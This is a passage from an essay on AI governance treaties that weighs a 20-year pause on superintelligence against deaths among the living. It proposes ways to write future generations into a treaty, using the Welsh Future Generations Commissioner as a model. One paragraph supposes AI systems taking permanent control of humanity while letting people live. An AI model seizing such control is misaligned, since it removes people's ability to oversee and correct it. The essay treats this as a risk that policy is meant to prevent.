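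Counting future people reverses the result. At about 130 million births a year, another 1,000 years of human history would bring 130 billion people, and 5% of that is 6.5 billion. The pause would mean roughly 760 million more deaths among people now alive, even on the generous assumption that superintelligence would have ended ordinary deaths at once. If a future life counts as much as a death prevented, the pause is worth it if at least 15 billion people are still to be born, which is about 115 years of births.

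People often confuse this calculation with intergenerational equity. In Brown Weiss's theory, each generation has rights whatever its size, and no generation knows how many will follow. By contrast, Bostrom recalls that, in his 2003 work, the goal of maximising the expected number of lives could justify even very long delays if they made humanity safer.

The tests differ more sharply if AI systems take permanent control but let people live and have children. The number of future lives might not fall at all, in which case a simple count would show no harm. Under the options test, the outcome would be almost as bad as extinction. Intergenerational equity therefore adds most to the case against loss of control, because future people would exist to hold the claim and their loss would not appear in a count of lives.

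The result also depends on the risk of extinction from other causes. If superintelligence would have protected humanity from war and engineered disease, the 20-year pause would leave people exposed to both. If those dangers carried more than about a 0.27% chance of extinction a year, the pause would make survival less likely, and the options test would count against it too.

### How the principle could enter a treaty

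The preambles of the two most detailed drafts justify limits on AI without mentioning future generations. The MIRI agreement opens with the prospect of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor", and Miotti's draft refers to consequences for "all humankind". Both phrases can include people not yet born, but neither requires a judge to consider them separately.

The easiest change would be to mention future generations in the preamble of an AI treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a preamble is part of the context for interpreting the rest of the treaty. The effect would be small, as in the many environmental treaties that already do this, but the mention would at least settle that intergenerational equity applies to AI.

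An article on interpretation would do more, if the drafters worded it carefully. Suppose a company asked for a medical exemption from the MIRI agreement's main training limit to train a very large biology model. An instruction to favour future generations would not settle the request, because they have an interest in both the cures and the safety. A rule to prefer whichever reading leaves later people freer to change course would usually give an answer. Here it would probably mean refusing the exemption until further tests were done, since the company could train the model later but nobody could recall it after a leak.

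Drafters could also require an impact assessment before the technical body raised a limit or granted an exemption. Wales offers a working example. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act makes public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and the government has published an integrated impact assessment of its first AI plan. The plan's aims are economic growth, better public services in Welsh and English, and skills, according to the Welsh Government's *AI plan for Wales*. A treaty assessment would have to address harder questions about what the decision could make irreversible, who would bear the risk in 50 years, and what future generations would lose if the proposal was rejected.

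Future generations also need someone to represent them. Brown Weiss suggests an ombudsman who investigates complaints and gives warnings, as an alternative to a guardian in court. The best-known existing office is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, whose *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* calls it the only statutory one of its kind in the world. The commissioner is independent and can advise public bodies, review how they apply the Act, carry out research and make recommendations (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026), but none of these powers can stop a decision.

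The Welsh commissioner's office has had mixed results. The commissioner credits it with influencing transport, education and climate policy. But the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that the current commissioner, Derek Walker, said he had been "frustrated at progress", and that Welsh auditors warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change". Business News Wales reports that the UN has created a Special Envoy for Future Generations on the Welsh model. In 2024, governments had only taken note of that idea, so an envoy would have little power over them.

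A guardian under an AI treaty would need more than the power to recommend, because a training run can finish before anybody answers a report. Drafters could let a guardian, as well as states, use the MIRI agreement's dispute procedure, and let the guardian suspend an exemption for, say, 90 days while the technical body gave written reasons. Governments may resist even this. From 2001, Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to examine bills. Parliament let the post lapse after one term, partly because members thought the office interfered too much. The guardian's mandate would also need limits, since later generations cannot correct a guardian who misjudges what they want. Confining the mandate to irreversible harm would avoid most arguments about their preferences.

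Intergenerational equity would matter most when states considered lifting a ban. Miotti's draft would require only evidence of safety, and the MIRI articles would require nothing. A review clause could add a requirement to publish estimates of the remaining risk and of what would be lost through another delay. Because a ban can also harm later generations, the clause should require states to justify ending the ban and, at regular intervals, to justify keeping it.

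Such a clause would have to specify the test that reviewers should apply. Suppose that after the 20-year pause, experts said that ten more years would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die in that time. A reviewer who counted only the living would end the pause, while one who wanted to conserve options would extend it, and both could say that they had given due regard to future generations.
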